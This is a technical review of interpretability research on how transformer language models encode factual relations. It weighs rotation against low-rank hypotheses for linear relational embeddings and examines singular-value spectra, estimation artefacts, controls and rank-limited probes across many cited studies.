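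A failed LRE therefore does not prove that no linear map exists. But a trained probe, unlike an LRE, can learn to extract information that the model never uses. Neither Valer and colleagues nor the factual-recall study edited the hidden states of these pretrained models to check whether the models use what the probes extract.

### Is the structure in the relation or in the subject?

An LRE looks like a description of a relation. It might instead mostly describe what the model has already stored in the subject's state.

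*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* proves that a one-layer transformer can memorise N subjects with R relations each if each subject's embedding contains all R of its answers, side by side in separate blocks. The MLP then only has to select the block for the queried relation. The embedding needs a width proportional to R log N, so doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed amount of width per relation.

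Small transformers trained on random facts learned a similar solution. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, a width of 128 was enough for perfect recall with learned embeddings, but the model needed 512 when the embeddings were random and fixed. A linear map for each relation could read the answers from the learned embeddings almost perfectly. The study then froze the MLP and wrote new random facts into the embeddings. The model answered many of them correctly without retraining, so the MLP had learned to select answers from the embeddings and not just to look up particular facts. When the embeddings were too narrow, about 80% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject.

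Selecting one block and discarding the rest is a low-rank operation, not a rotation. But the theory concerns a one-layer model with random facts, and the evidence from pretrained models shows only that their states contain the answers in linear form.

Hernandez and colleagues have suggestive evidence from GPT-J that the subject's state can still hold a fact when the model's output is false. They misled the model with prompts that, for example, stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then had it complete the sentence a third time. On almost 12,000 prompts of this type, the model's top answer was the true one only 2% of the time, while an LRE applied to the last mention of the subject ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

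Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. Their "entity lens" resembles an LRE, but its prompt mentions no relation. For example, to study countries, they use the prompt "{} is known for", with a country's name in place of the braces, and compute a Jacobian Jᵢ for each of several reference countries sᵢ. To read a new country s, they average Jᵢ(s − sᵢ) over the reference countries and apply the unembedding. This ranks what the model associates more with s than with the reference countries. For Russia, the ranking might start with "vodka" or "Kremlin".

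They then asked the model about a specific relation and looked up where its answer fell in this ranking. Across 28 relations in Olmo-3-7B, the typical rank predicted the faithfulness of the relation's LRE, with a rank correlation of 0.74, or 0.78 after they controlled for how common the answers were and how many subjects shared each answer. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, applying the unembedding directly to the subject's state predicted faithfulness better. That readout doesn't depend on the relation either, so it supports the same conclusion.

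The number of possible answers explains some of the exceptions. The LRE for the gender of a name did better than the lens predicted, probably because there are only two likely answers. The LREs for a person's father, a person's mother and a company's CEO did worse, with a faithfulness of 5% to 7%.

The lens was much less useful for individual facts. Within a relation, the median correlation between a fact's ranks under the lens and under the LRE was 0.24. Rohweder and colleagues attribute part of this to the data. When asked where people had studied, the model began 54 of 91 answers with "University", which is little evidence that it knew the institution. Names can also be ambiguous. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens returned "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel better.

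Rohweder and colleagues also combined the constant from one relation's LRE with the matrix from another's, using pairs of relations that have the same subjects. If the matrix encoded the relation, this swap should have made the answers wrong. One test used the capitals and largest cities of 22 countries where the two differ, so that the answers would be distinct. The other used the sports and playing positions of 24 athletes.

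| Object | Number of subjects | Correct with own matrix | Correct with the other relation's matrix | Correct with the constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

Most of the answers stayed the same after the swap, so in these cases the constant determines which relation the LRE computes, and the matrix supplies information about the subject. But capitals and largest cities are similar relations, and a matrix from the currency prompt gave only 6 correct capitals and 5 correct largest cities. Fathers and mothers would have been a better test, because both answers are people, but their LREs almost never gave the right name even without a swap.

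The matrix and the constant can't play the same roles for every relation. For English morphology, the matrix works almost as well without the constant, so the matrix itself must distinguish "walked" from "walking".

Christ and colleagues reached a related conclusion, that the operators extract broad properties, such as "country", and not specific relations. They applied each relation's operator, including its constant, to the subjects of every other relation. The operators for the gender associated with occupations, university degrees and character traits were interchangeable, with a faithfulness of about 65% in any combination. The occupation operator did better on character traits than the operator made for them. Gender has few possible answers, so a bias towards one of them could account for some of this. But they also found a similar group of operators for countries, covering subjects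 as different as landmarks and languages.

If so, an operator should also return a country for a landmark that doesn't exist. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models questions about invented subjects, such as which country "Tedoso Hall" is in. The right response is to decline, but one answer was "United States". They measured the linearity of each relation separately, by fitting an affine map to real facts and testing it on other real facts. Across 15 relations, the models made up answers more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84.

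This is consistent with a general-purpose country extractor, but Lu and colleagues did not test whether the map causes the false answers. Relations with a few very common answers could be easier both to fit and to guess. Their controls suggest this is not the full explanation but do not rule it out.

### Pretraining frequency

The contents of a subject's state depend on the training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the subjects and objects of factual relations appeared together in the training text of three models. For the two OLMo models, they searched about two trillion tokens in the batches used to train the models, so they could compare the counts with LREs from eight stages of training.

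The success rate of LRE edits correlated at r = 0.82 with the logarithm of the average number of times subjects and objects appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for that of the objects. Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time, on average, once subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 to 2,000 times in GPT-J and OLMo-7B, or about 4,400 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. It made little difference whether the model reached this number early or late in training.

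How often subjects and objects appear together in the training data may explain why some relations that a model completes accurately are still hard to decode linearly. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but only 44% of the edits worked. The stars and their constellations had appeared together just 21 times on average.

These are correlations, and Merullo and colleagues did not retrain a model on altered data to test whether linearity would change. Frequency also leaves much unexplained. In Olmo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between LRE faithfulness and the number of documents that mention both subject and object, well below the 0.74 for their lens. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Merullo and colleagues measured edits rather than faithfulness.

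### Why a good linear map does not settle the question

A rotation and a low-rank map can both have high faithfulness. Suppose hidden states have four coordinates, and every row of the unembedding has zeros in the last two. One operator rotates the first two coordinates by a quarter turn and leaves the others alone. A second operator makes the same turn but sets the last two coordinates to zero. Both operators give every token the same score, so their faithfulness is identical, although the first is a rotation and the second has rank 2.

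The scaling factor β multiplies all the singular values of W by the same number, and researchers choose it to improve the LRE's performance. The absolute size of the singular values is therefore not very informative, and only their ratios can distinguish a rotation times a constant from a low-rank map.

Failures are more informative, provided that every linear map fails and not just the one found by a particular estimation method. If no linear or affine map at any layer could map companies to their CEOs, neither hypothesis could be right about that relation.

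## What singular-value spectra can and cannot show

Roughly equal singular values suggest that an operator is a rotation times a constant, and a few values much larger than the rest suggest a low-rank map. But these patterns can mislead even when researchers know the operator exactly, and in practice they have to estimate it from limited data.

### Rotations that need only a low-rank update

Suppose hidden states have four coordinates, and the matrix R turns the first two by 30 degrees and leaves the others alone. The singular values of R are 1, 1, 1 and 1. A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so to change a state s into Rs, it must write the difference, (R − I)s. For s = (5, 0, 2, 0), the new state is (4.33, 2.5, 2, 0), and the layer writes (−0.67, 2.5, 0, 0). The singular values of R − I are 0.518, 0.518, 0 and 0. In general, a plane that turns by an angle θ contributes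 two singular values of 2 sin(θ/2) to R − I, and a plane that stays still contributes two zeros.

The layer therefore carries out a full-rank rotation with a rank-2 update. Researchers will correctly find a flat spectrum if they compare the states before and after the layer, and a low-rank map if they study only the layer's output.

| Operator W | Singular values of W | Eigenvalues of W | Singular values of W − I |
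|---|---|---|---|
| Turn one plane by 30° | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.87 ± 0.5i, 1, 1 | 0.518, 0.518, 0, 0 |
| Turn both planes by 30° | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.87 ± 0.5i, twice | 0.518, 0.518, 0.518, 0.518 |
| Project onto one plane | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Project onto one plane, then turn it by 30° | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.87 ± 0.5i, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0.518, 0.518 |

At GPT-J's width of 4,096, rotating one plane takes only a rank-2 update, but rotating all 2,048 planes takes a full-rank one. To apply a low-rank operator that keeps only ten dimensions of a state, the layers would have to write an update of rank 4,086 to cancel the others. There is little need for this if later layers can ignore the unwanted dimensions.

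This argument applies only when the subject and object share a token position. In "The capital of France is", the model predicts "Paris" at "is", and information from "France" can get there only through attention heads. The residual stream does not copy the hidden state at "France" to that position, so there is no identity matrix to subtract.

Subtracting the identity also matters in real models. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobian J of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. They measured the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and the 64 output directions it sends them to. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama it rose from about 0.04 near the start of the network to 0.70 near the end, so late layers look almost symmetric. For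 J − I, which leaves out the copy of the input that the residual stream carries forward, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 throughout. The late layers' symmetry therefore comes mainly from that copy.

### The turn that singular values leave out

In the table, projecting onto a plane gives the same singular values whether or not a turn follows. The polar decomposition separates the two. If the singular value decomposition of W is UΣVᵀ, then

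W = QS, with Q = UVᵀ and S = VΣVᵀ

S stretches space along perpendicular axes without turning it, and Q is an orthogonal map. The singular values of W describe only S, so they place no constraint on Q. In the example of the projection followed by a turn, S is the projection and Q turns the plane by 30 degrees. Q can be any orthogonal map on the other two dimensions, because S has already set them to zero.

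Eigenvalues also show this turn, but they don't always agree with the polar decomposition. The earlier matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has both eigenvalues equal to 1, which suggests no turning, yet its Q turns the plane 26.6 degrees clockwise. The two can differ because eigenvalues describe what happens when a map is applied repeatedly, while the polar decomposition describes a single application.

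Complex eigenvalues are weak evidence for a rotation. Fernando and Guitchounts found that about 98% of the eigenvalues of their average Jacobians were complex, and concluded that the models send information through rotating pairs of directions that don't show up in the singular values. But a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent normal random numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so almost 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too.

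Fernando and Guitchounts also describe the early layers of Llama as "near-pure rotators", but they use the word in a different sense from the rotation hypothesis. They found that the input and output directions of these layers hardly overlap, which is also true of many matrices that distort lengths severely. The largest singular value of these layers is about a million times the smallest, whereas for a rotation the ratio is 1.

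### Same spectrum, different behaviour

Maps with identical singular values can behave differently when applied twice. Feng and Li (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, tested whether applying a trained attention head's map twice has the same effect as applying it once, up to a constant factor. The map is a matrix T that combines the head's value and output matrices and takes the state at the attended position to what the head writes. Feng and Li's closure score is the squared cosine between T² and T, treating each matrix as one long vector. A projection scores 1, a projection followed by a turn of 30 degrees scores 0.75, and a projection followed by a quarter turn scores 0, although all three have the same singular values.

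They then scrambled how each of the 7,304 heads in nine models connects the directions it reads to the directions it writes. The scrambling preserved every singular value, both subspaces and the angles between them. The median closure score fell from 0.336 to 0.0001, and 98.6% of heads scored higher in their original form. Scrambling with random orthogonal matrices, which doesn't depend on a choice of axes, gave nearly the same result.

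Training had therefore produced structure that the spectrum omits, including signs. In the three largest models surveyed (13 to 235 billion parameters), between 69% and 76% of the heads with a score of at least 0.9 had a negative constant factor, so a second application reverses the direction of the first. Singular values are never negative, so the spectrum can't show this sign. The experiment changed the matrices without running the altered models, so it does not show that a model's predictions depend on closure.

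Fernando and Guitchounts ran something close to the reverse experiment, keeping the eigenvalues of each layer's Jacobian and removing the part of the matrix that the eigenvalues don't determine. In Llama, this raised the effective rank of the product of all the layers' Jacobians from 7.1 to 45.4. So although singular values alone can miss a rotation, a researcher who reports only eigenvalues can miss how many dimensions survive.

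Small singular values may also matter more than their size suggests. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied the bilinear form that sets how strongly a head attends from one token to another. If r and s are the two hidden states, the score is a sum of terms

(r · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · s)

where σₖ is a singular value and uₖ and vₖ are its output and input directions. The test sentences mention two people, and the model has to identify the one who receives something. In the small model Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough to account for a head's preference for a token. The largest terms often belonged to some of the smallest singular values. When Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the spectrum, the concentration in a few terms disappeared.

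A small singular value σₖ can still contribute a large term to a map's output if hidden states are large along the corresponding input direction. Suppose a map has singular values 1 and 0.1, and hidden states typically vary by 1 unit along the first input direction and 100 units along the second. The outputs then vary by 1 and 10 units, so deleting the smaller singular value would remove most of the variation in the output. To count the dimensions that matter, a researcher should weight each input direction by how much the hidden states vary along it.

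### Dependence on coordinates

Lengths and angles depend on the choice of coordinates, so whether a map is a rotation also depends on that choice. The quarter turn whose matrix has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) has singular values 1 and 1. If we double the second coordinate of every vector, the matrix of the same map has rows (0, −0.5) and (2, 0), and its singular values are 2 and 0.5. The rank is still 2 and the eigenvalues are still i and −i.

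In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that any claim about a model's representations should specify which changes of coordinates leave the representation essentially the same. They classify common measurements by which changes preserve them. Any invertible change preserves the exact rank of a set of hidden states. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve effective rank and angles, because these depend on an inner product, the rule that assigns lengths and angles to vectors. Rotations and reflections also preserve absolute distances, but scaling does not.

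If A changes the coordinates of a space, an operator W from that space to itself becomes AWA⁻¹. If the subject and object vectors come from different spaces, each space can have its own change of coordinates, A for subjects and B for objects, and W becomes BWA⁻¹.

| Permitted changes of coordinates | What survives within one space | What survives between two spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible change | Rank, eigenvalues | Rank |
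| Orthogonal maps and uniform scaling | Rank, eigenvalues, singular values | Rank, ratios of singular values |
| Orthogonal maps only | Rank, eigenvalues, singular values | Rank, singular values |

Exact rank is the most robust property of the spectrum but the least useful in practice, so researchers use effective rank instead. Effective rank depends on the inner product, which is a problem for the low-rank hypothesis. For example, a map between two spaces with singular values 1 and 0.01 has an effective rank of about 1, but multiplying the output coordinate that corresponds to the smaller value by 100 makes both values 1 and raises the effective rank to 2.

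The rotation hypothesis has a further problem when s comes from one layer and o from another. Suppose W is an orthogonal map and the coordinates of the two layers can rotate independently. Choosing A = I and B = Wᵀ gives BWA⁻¹ = WᵀW = I, which has no rotation angles. Other choices of B can produce any other angles, or a reflection. We can still ask whether W preserves lengths and angles, but its eigenvalues and rotation angles have no meaning until the researcher decides which vector in one layer corresponds to which vector in the other.

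In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream provides a natural correspondence between the coordinates of different layers. Each layer adds to the same running sum, so rotating the coordinates at one layer requires the same rotation at every layer, and A and B must be equal. This justifies comparing layers coordinate by coordinate, but a direction may still have different meanings in different layers. Yao and colleagues criticise researchers who move directions between layers merely because the vectors have the same length.

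RMSNorm is also a reason to use the ordinary dot product as the stream's inner product, because it is sensitive to stretching the stream but not to rotating it. This reason does not apply to queries and keys. Yao and colleagues point out that in standard attention, any invertible matrix can transform the queries without changing the attention scores, provided a compensating matrix transforms the keys. Rotary position encoding restricts this freedom but still allows each plane to be stretched separately. A claim that a relation rotates a model's key vectors would therefore depend on arbitrary details of the weights. The combined query-key and value-output matrices avoid this problem because they act on the stream's own coordinates.

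Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a trained model's weights is a fact about that model, but they argue that researchers must show that the same geometry recurs across training runs before drawing general conclusions from it.

An earlier proposal also derived an inner product from theory, using the covariance of the unembedding rows so that concepts that vary independently would be perpendicular. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether this inner product helps carry concepts from one language to another, using 17 models and four language pairs. The inner product did no better than a control that matched only its spectrum (p = 0.95). Any benefit could therefore come from rescaling large and small directions, even if the theory behind the particular directions is wrong.

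### Errors of estimation

A spectrum can also reflect the method that produced the matrix. Suppose a relation is a rotation R in 4,096 dimensions, and a researcher has 50 word pairs in which R maps each subject's vector exactly to its object's vector. Many matrices fit these pairs perfectly, and ordinary least-squares software usually returns the one with the smallest norm, which is R multiplied by the projection onto the span of the 50 subject vectors. This matrix has 50 singular values of 1 and 4,046 of 0, so the rotation looks like a rank-50 map.

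The researcher could instead look for the matrix closest to the identity that fits the pairs. This matrix differs from the identity by a matrix of rank at most 50, so its own rank is at least 4,046. The two methods fit the data equally well but give opposite impressions of the rank. LREs avoid this particular limit because a Jacobian can have full rank even if it comes from a single example.

Regularisation, which penalises large matrix entries to prevent overfitting, distorts the spectrum in a different way. Ridge regression, the standard version, multiplies the part of the map that acts on a given direction by λ/(λ + α), where λ is the sum of the subjects' squared coordinates along that direction and α is the strength of the penalty. If the true map is a rotation, α is 1, and λ is 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 in four directions, the fitted singular values are 0.99, 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09. This decline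 comes from the distribution of the subjects, not from the relation. Yao and colleagues note that such a penalty also introduces an inner product, even when the rest of the method doesn't need one.

Hidden states often vary much more along a few directions than along all the others. If one direction accounts for 99% of the objects' squared length, a rank-1 map that predicts only this direction leaves 1% of the squared length unexplained, but it may give every subject the same answer. Subtracting the average vector helps if the dominant direction is common to all words. Rescaling all directions to equal variance gives low-variance directions more weight, but it also amplifies their noise.

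Constraints on a fitted map affect its spectrum even more directly. Orthogonal maps are usually fitted with the Procrustes method, which computes the singular value decomposition of OXᵀ, where the columns of O are the objects' vectors, and replaces all the singular values with 1. The resulting map has a flat spectrum even if the pairs are meaningless. Likewise, a map restricted to rank 10 has at most ten non-zero singular values. Evidence for the constraint can therefore come only from the map's accuracy on pairs that weren't used to fit it, not from its spectrum.

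That accuracy also needs careful interpretation. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, for example, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) fitted rotations between languages, not relations. Language models judge factual claims less accurately in other languages than in English, so the researchers shifted and rotated each language's hidden states to match those for the same claims in English. They fitted the rotations on only 750 claims, while the hidden states had at least 3,072 dimensions, so the data left the rotation undetermined in most directions. Those directions, however, carried at most 1.7% of the hidden states for new claims.

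The table gives average results for eight models and seven languages. The score is the probability that a model rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Change to the hidden states | Score |
|---|---|
| Fitted rotation and shift | 0.853 |
| None | 0.820 |
| Unrestricted linear map | 0.786 |
| Random rotation of matched size | 0.658 |
| Rotation and shift fitted to mismatched claims | 0.621 |

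The rotation outperformed the unrestricted map, and Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the constraint is responsible. With so few claims, an unrestricted least-squares map overfits, as they acknowledge, and a constraint can prevent this even if it is only roughly correct, so the true map between languages may not be a rotation. A linear map with well-chosen regularisation would be a stronger baseline.

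An attention head has low rank by design. Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096 and heads of 128 dimensions, so at least 3,968 of the singular values of a head's value-output matrix are zero before any training. A head could still rotate the 128 dimensions it reads into the 128 it writes, in which case its non-zero singular values would be equal. Only the shape of the non-zero part of the spectrum is evidence of what the head has learned.

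### Controls

Many of these errors show up when a result is compared with what the same method produces without the hypothesised structure. The simplest control is to shuffle the pairs, so that France goes with Tokyo and Japan with Rome, and repeat the fit. In the study by Ahmad and colleagues, the rotations fitted to correct and mismatched claims had identical spectra, but one improved the models' judgements and the other made them much worse.

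Shuffling also provides a baseline for measures of fit. When Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations between language models, they used a score that equals 1 if an exact rotation connects the two sets of vectors. The score was 0.77 for matching words and 0.40 for shuffled ones. Without the control, 0.40 might have looked like a partial success. They also compared the models without fitting anything, by correlating the cosine similarities between words in one model with those between the same words in another, much like the dot-product check for relations.

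For relations, the method of shuffling matters. A map fitted after shuffling which capital goes with which country can still move a country's vector towards capitals in general. The difference between the real and shuffled fits therefore measures how well the map captures individual pairs, not how well it maps to the right category.

Random matrices are a useful baseline for spectra. The singular values of a large square matrix of independent random numbers decline gradually from a maximum to almost zero, so a smooth decline alone is not a sign of learning. The baseline for an attention head has to be a product of two thin random matrices, like the head itself, because such products can exceed the limits that hold for a single random matrix. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* compares two trained heads with a random baseline. One head follows the baseline closely, while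 the other has a few singular values that clearly stand out.

A low effective rank in a Jacobian across many layers needs to be compared with a baseline from the same model. In Llama, Fernando and Guitchounts found an effective rank of about 436 for the last layer alone, but only 6.7 for all 32 layers together. They computed effective rank from the entropy of the squared singular values, which gives k for a matrix with k equal non-zero singular values. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank for all the layers was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards. Their text samples were ordinary Wikipedia passages with no particular relation in common. An LRE's matrix is also a Jacobian across many layers, so its effective rank could be low whatever the relation. To show that the relation is responsible, a researcher would have to compare the LRE's effective rank with that of Jacobians from unrelated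 prompts.

The most direct control is to run the analysis on data generated by a known map. The researcher multiplies the real subject vectors by a known rotation, adds noise, and runs the whole analysis on the result. Using real subject vectors is important because it preserves their dominant directions, which purely synthetic data would lack. If the analysis reports a low-rank map even though the true map is a rotation, as in the example with 50 pairs, then a low-rank result from the real objects can't count as evidence against the rotation hypothesis. Repeating the test with a known low-rank map checks whether the analysis mistakes low-rank maps for rotations.

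### A near-isometry measure

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Attention to Connection Laplacian*, appear to offer large-scale evidence for rotations in language models. The connection Laplacian is a tool from geometry for comparing vectors at different points after carrying them from one point to another. They describe attention in these terms. For each pair of tokens, they average the value-output matrices of all the heads in a layer, weighted by how strongly each head attends from one token to the other. They then measure how close the resulting map W is to an orthogonal map times a constant:

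δ = ‖WᵀW − μI‖ / (μd)

Here d is the width, μ is the average squared singular value, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A constant multiple of an orthogonal map has δ = 0. In the middle layers, δ averaged 0.096 for GPT-2 Small and 0.057 for Llama-3-8B. Lin and colleagues conclude that maps in larger models are closer to scaled rotations or reflections.

The low values are misleading, however, because the formula divides by d, while the norm of μI is only μ√d. Writing δ in terms of the singular values σᵢ makes the consequence clear:

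δ² = 1/N − 1/d, with N = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

The participation ratio, N, is another measure of effective rank. It equals d for a rotation in d dimensions and k for a map with k equal non-zero singular values. Applying the formula to the average scores gives an approximate N for each model.

| Map | Width d | δ | N | N as a share of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 0.096 | 95 | 12% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 0.065 | 206 | 13% |
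| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.052 | 339 | 8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 0.057 | 286 | 7% |
| Random matrix | 4,096 | 0.016 | 2,048 | 50% |

A random matrix scores better than any of the models, even though it is nothing like a rotation. A map with about 286 equal singular values and 3,810 zeros would get the same score as Llama. Relative to its width, Llama is further from a rotation than GPT-2 Small, so the apparent trend with size comes from dividing by d.

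In Llama-3-8B, the averaged map cannot be a rotation of the whole residual stream. Each attention layer has eight sets of 128-dimensional value vectors, so the map has a rank of at most 1,024, and at least three quarters of its singular values are zero. The map could only be a rotation within a subspace, which δ doesn't measure.

Lin and colleagues also report that in Llama's middle layers, the diagonal entries of WᵀW average 0.141, about 20 times the off-diagonal average of 0.0068. But each row has 4,095 off-diagonal entries, and the square root of the sum of their squares is typically at least 0.43, about three times the diagonal entry.

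Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about how the model encodes relations. The maps describe how one attention layer moves information between tokens in Wikipedia text, whatever the tokens mean, and leave out the MLP layers. An attention layer could copy the vector for France to a later position without distorting it, and the rest of the network could still use a low-rank map to get from France to Paris.

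## How many dimensions a relation uses

Researchers make three different claims when they call relations low-rank. The narrowest is that a single relation's operator has few large singular values. Another is that the information about the object lies in a small subspace of the subject's hidden state. The broadest is that the operators of many relations are mixtures of a few shared matrices.

A relation's operator can have full rank even when the relevant information lies in a small subspace. Suppose ten of the 4,096 coordinates of a country's vector determine its capital. A rotation could carry all 4,096 coordinates along, so its rank would be 4,096 rather than ten. Full-rank rotations can also share components. If J is the matrix that makes a quarter turn in every plane, then cos θ I + sin θ J turns every plane by θ. A hundred such rotations with different angles are all linear combinations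 of I and J, yet each has rank 4,096. However, the output of a rank-ten operator depends on at most ten directions of the subject's vector.

### Inverting a relation operator

When Hernandez and colleagues edited a subject's hidden state by inverting an LRE, they kept only the largest singular values of its matrix W. The full inverse divides by every singular value, so it amplifies errors along the directions that W shrinks. Suppose W has singular values 2 and 0.01, and we want to change the output by (2, 0) but our estimate of that change is (2, 0.05). The full inverse gives (1, 5), where the error is five times the intended edit. Leaving out the smaller singular value gives (1, 0).

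In GPT-J, edits worked better as the rank rose to about 256 out of 4,096, then worse. Faithfulness also rose at first but then levelled off. The levelling off is the more direct evidence for a low effective rank, because it means the singular values after the 256th hardly affect the LRE's answers. The drop in how well edits worked is evidence against the map being a rotation times a constant. A rotation times a constant has no small singular values, so lowering the rank of its inverse could only remove information.

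Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used the low-rank inverse to find directions for concepts such as "located in France". They estimated a linear relational embedding (LRE) for the relation, applied its inverse to the model's states for "France", and scaled the result to length 1. To classify a city, they chose the country whose direction had the largest dot product with the city's hidden state. To make the model place Paris in Germany, they subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany at every layer. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, a looser standard than Hernandez and colleagues used.

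They compared the method with training a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, on the hidden states, and with averaging the states of all French cities. The results below are for Llama-2-7B.

| Method | Correct classifications | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank inverse | 81% | 78% |
| SVM | 73% | 69% |
| Averaged states | 70% | 55% |

These results used an inverse of rank 192. Performance peaked at a rank of about 200, which discards more than 95% of the dimensions. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the largest singular values capture the important components of a relation. A classifier for 21 countries consists of 21 directions, so its rank is at most 21 whatever the rank of the inverse. The inverse's rank mainly controls how much noise those directions contain, so the peak near 200 does not mean that a relation uses about 200 dimensions.

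A steep spectrum may also have little to do with relations. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden froze the nonlinear parts of several models at the values they take for a given prompt. This turns the computation into one matrix per input token, and the matrices together reproduce the model's output almost exactly. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", the matrices had extremely low effective rank, although the prompt doesn't ask for a fact about a subject. Golden's matrices start from the input embeddings and leave out how the frozen parts respond to a change in the input, so they aren't an exact baseline for LREs. But together with the low effective rank that Fernando and Guitchounts found for ordinary text, they suggest that an LRE's steep spectrum could come from the model's general behaviour.

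### Few answers need few dimensions

The number of possible answers also limits the rank an operator needs. Suppose a relation has k answers, and an affine map Ws + b takes every subject exactly to the vector for its answer. If b is the average of the k answer vectors, W only has to produce their differences from the average, which span at most k − 1 dimensions. A relation whose answers are five continents therefore needs a rank of at most 4, and one whose answers are two genders needs a rank of 1.

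The relation between a landmark and its continent will look low-rank whether the model encodes it as a rotation or as a low-rank map. Even if GPT-J rotated the landmark's entire hidden state to get to the continent, a researcher could project the result onto the four dimensions that separate the continents and still get every answer right.

A relation can use fewer dimensions than the upper limit of k − 1, because several answers can share a dimension. The ten digits in Paccanaro and Hinton's experiment needed only two dimensions.

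Hernandez and colleagues list the number of distinct answers in their dataset and the rank they chose for the inverse in GPT-J:

| Relation | Distinct answers | Rank of the inverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name to gender | 2 | 17 |
| Occupation to gender | 2 | 34 |
| Landmark to continent | 5 | 158 |
| Person to instrument | 6 | 198 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 68 |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 182 |
| Adjective to superlative | 79 | 143 |
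| Adjective to antonym | 95 | 243 |

Across all 46 relations, the rank correlation between the number of answers and the chosen rank of the inverse is about 0.67, so relations with fewer answers tend to have a lower-rank inverse. However, the chosen rank exceeds the number of answers for 42 of the 46. The inverse for occupations has rank 34, whereas one dimension would be enough to tell two genders apart.

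There are two likely reasons. Hernandez and colleagues chose whichever rank gave the most successful edits, and a smaller one might have done nearly as well. The LRE also predicts the model's entire final state, which varies in more ways than the answer does. The ranks in the table therefore don't measure how many dimensions each relation needs.

### Full rank on paper

Rank and effective rank can differ greatly. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) studied two kinds of attention head in Llama-2-7B: concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of an earlier word, and token induction heads, which copy its exact tokens. For each kind, they added the value-output matrices of the top 80 heads and multiplied hidden states by the sum.

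They then tested the kind of shift used with older word vectors, such as Athens − Greece + China, and checked whether the nearest word in the task was Beijing. Accuracy reached 80% with the concept heads' matrix, compared with 47% for the raw hidden states. The token heads' matrix worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Unrelated information in the hidden state can therefore make a relation look less regular than it is.

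Each head in this model has a rank of at most 128, but the sum of 80 heads' matrices can have the full rank of 4,096. Feucht and colleagues found that the summed matrices appeared to have full rank. When they kept only the 256 largest singular values, the arithmetic worked as well as before. Counting non-zero singular values would therefore have overstated the number of dimensions needed by a factor of at least 16.

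Accuracy can survive a cut to 256 dimensions even if the heads don't concentrate meaning in those dimensions. Projecting points from 4,096 dimensions onto 256 randomly chosen ones and rescaling typically changes the distance between two points by only about 4%, and nearest neighbours often stay the same after a change of that size. Feucht and colleagues applied the same cut to the sum of all the model's heads, and accuracy held up there too. To show that the top 256 directions are special, they would have to compare them with 256 random ones.

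### Small subspaces of the hidden state

Limiting the rank of a probe is a more direct way to measure where information lies. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (*Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, 2026) trained probes of the form W = AB, where A reduces the hidden state to r numbers and B turns these into a score for each possible object. If a probe with r = 10 is as accurate as an unrestricted one, ten dimensions contain all the information about the object that a linear probe can use.

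One study used 41 relations from T-REx to compare transformers with Mamba models, which process text without attention. In the transformers, a single direction accounts for much of the variation between hidden states, while in Mamba models the variation is spread far more evenly. Yet the two kinds of model had similar accuracy at each rank limit, and removing the directions with the most variance, or keeping only those, affected both similarly. A transformer evidently doesn't store most of its facts in its dominant direction, so a researcher can't count a relation's dimensions by looking for the largest variance.

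These probes reveal little about how a model gets from a subject to an object. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz gave the models sentences that state the fact and read the hidden state at the last token of the object. In a sentence about the history of Western culture in Europe, the probe for "continent" reads the state at "Europe", so it mostly has to recognise a word that the model has just processed. It measures how many dimensions separate the objects from one another, and the few-answers argument already implies that this number will be small for "continent". Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also note that their evidence is correlational, since they did not test whether the models use these dimensions.

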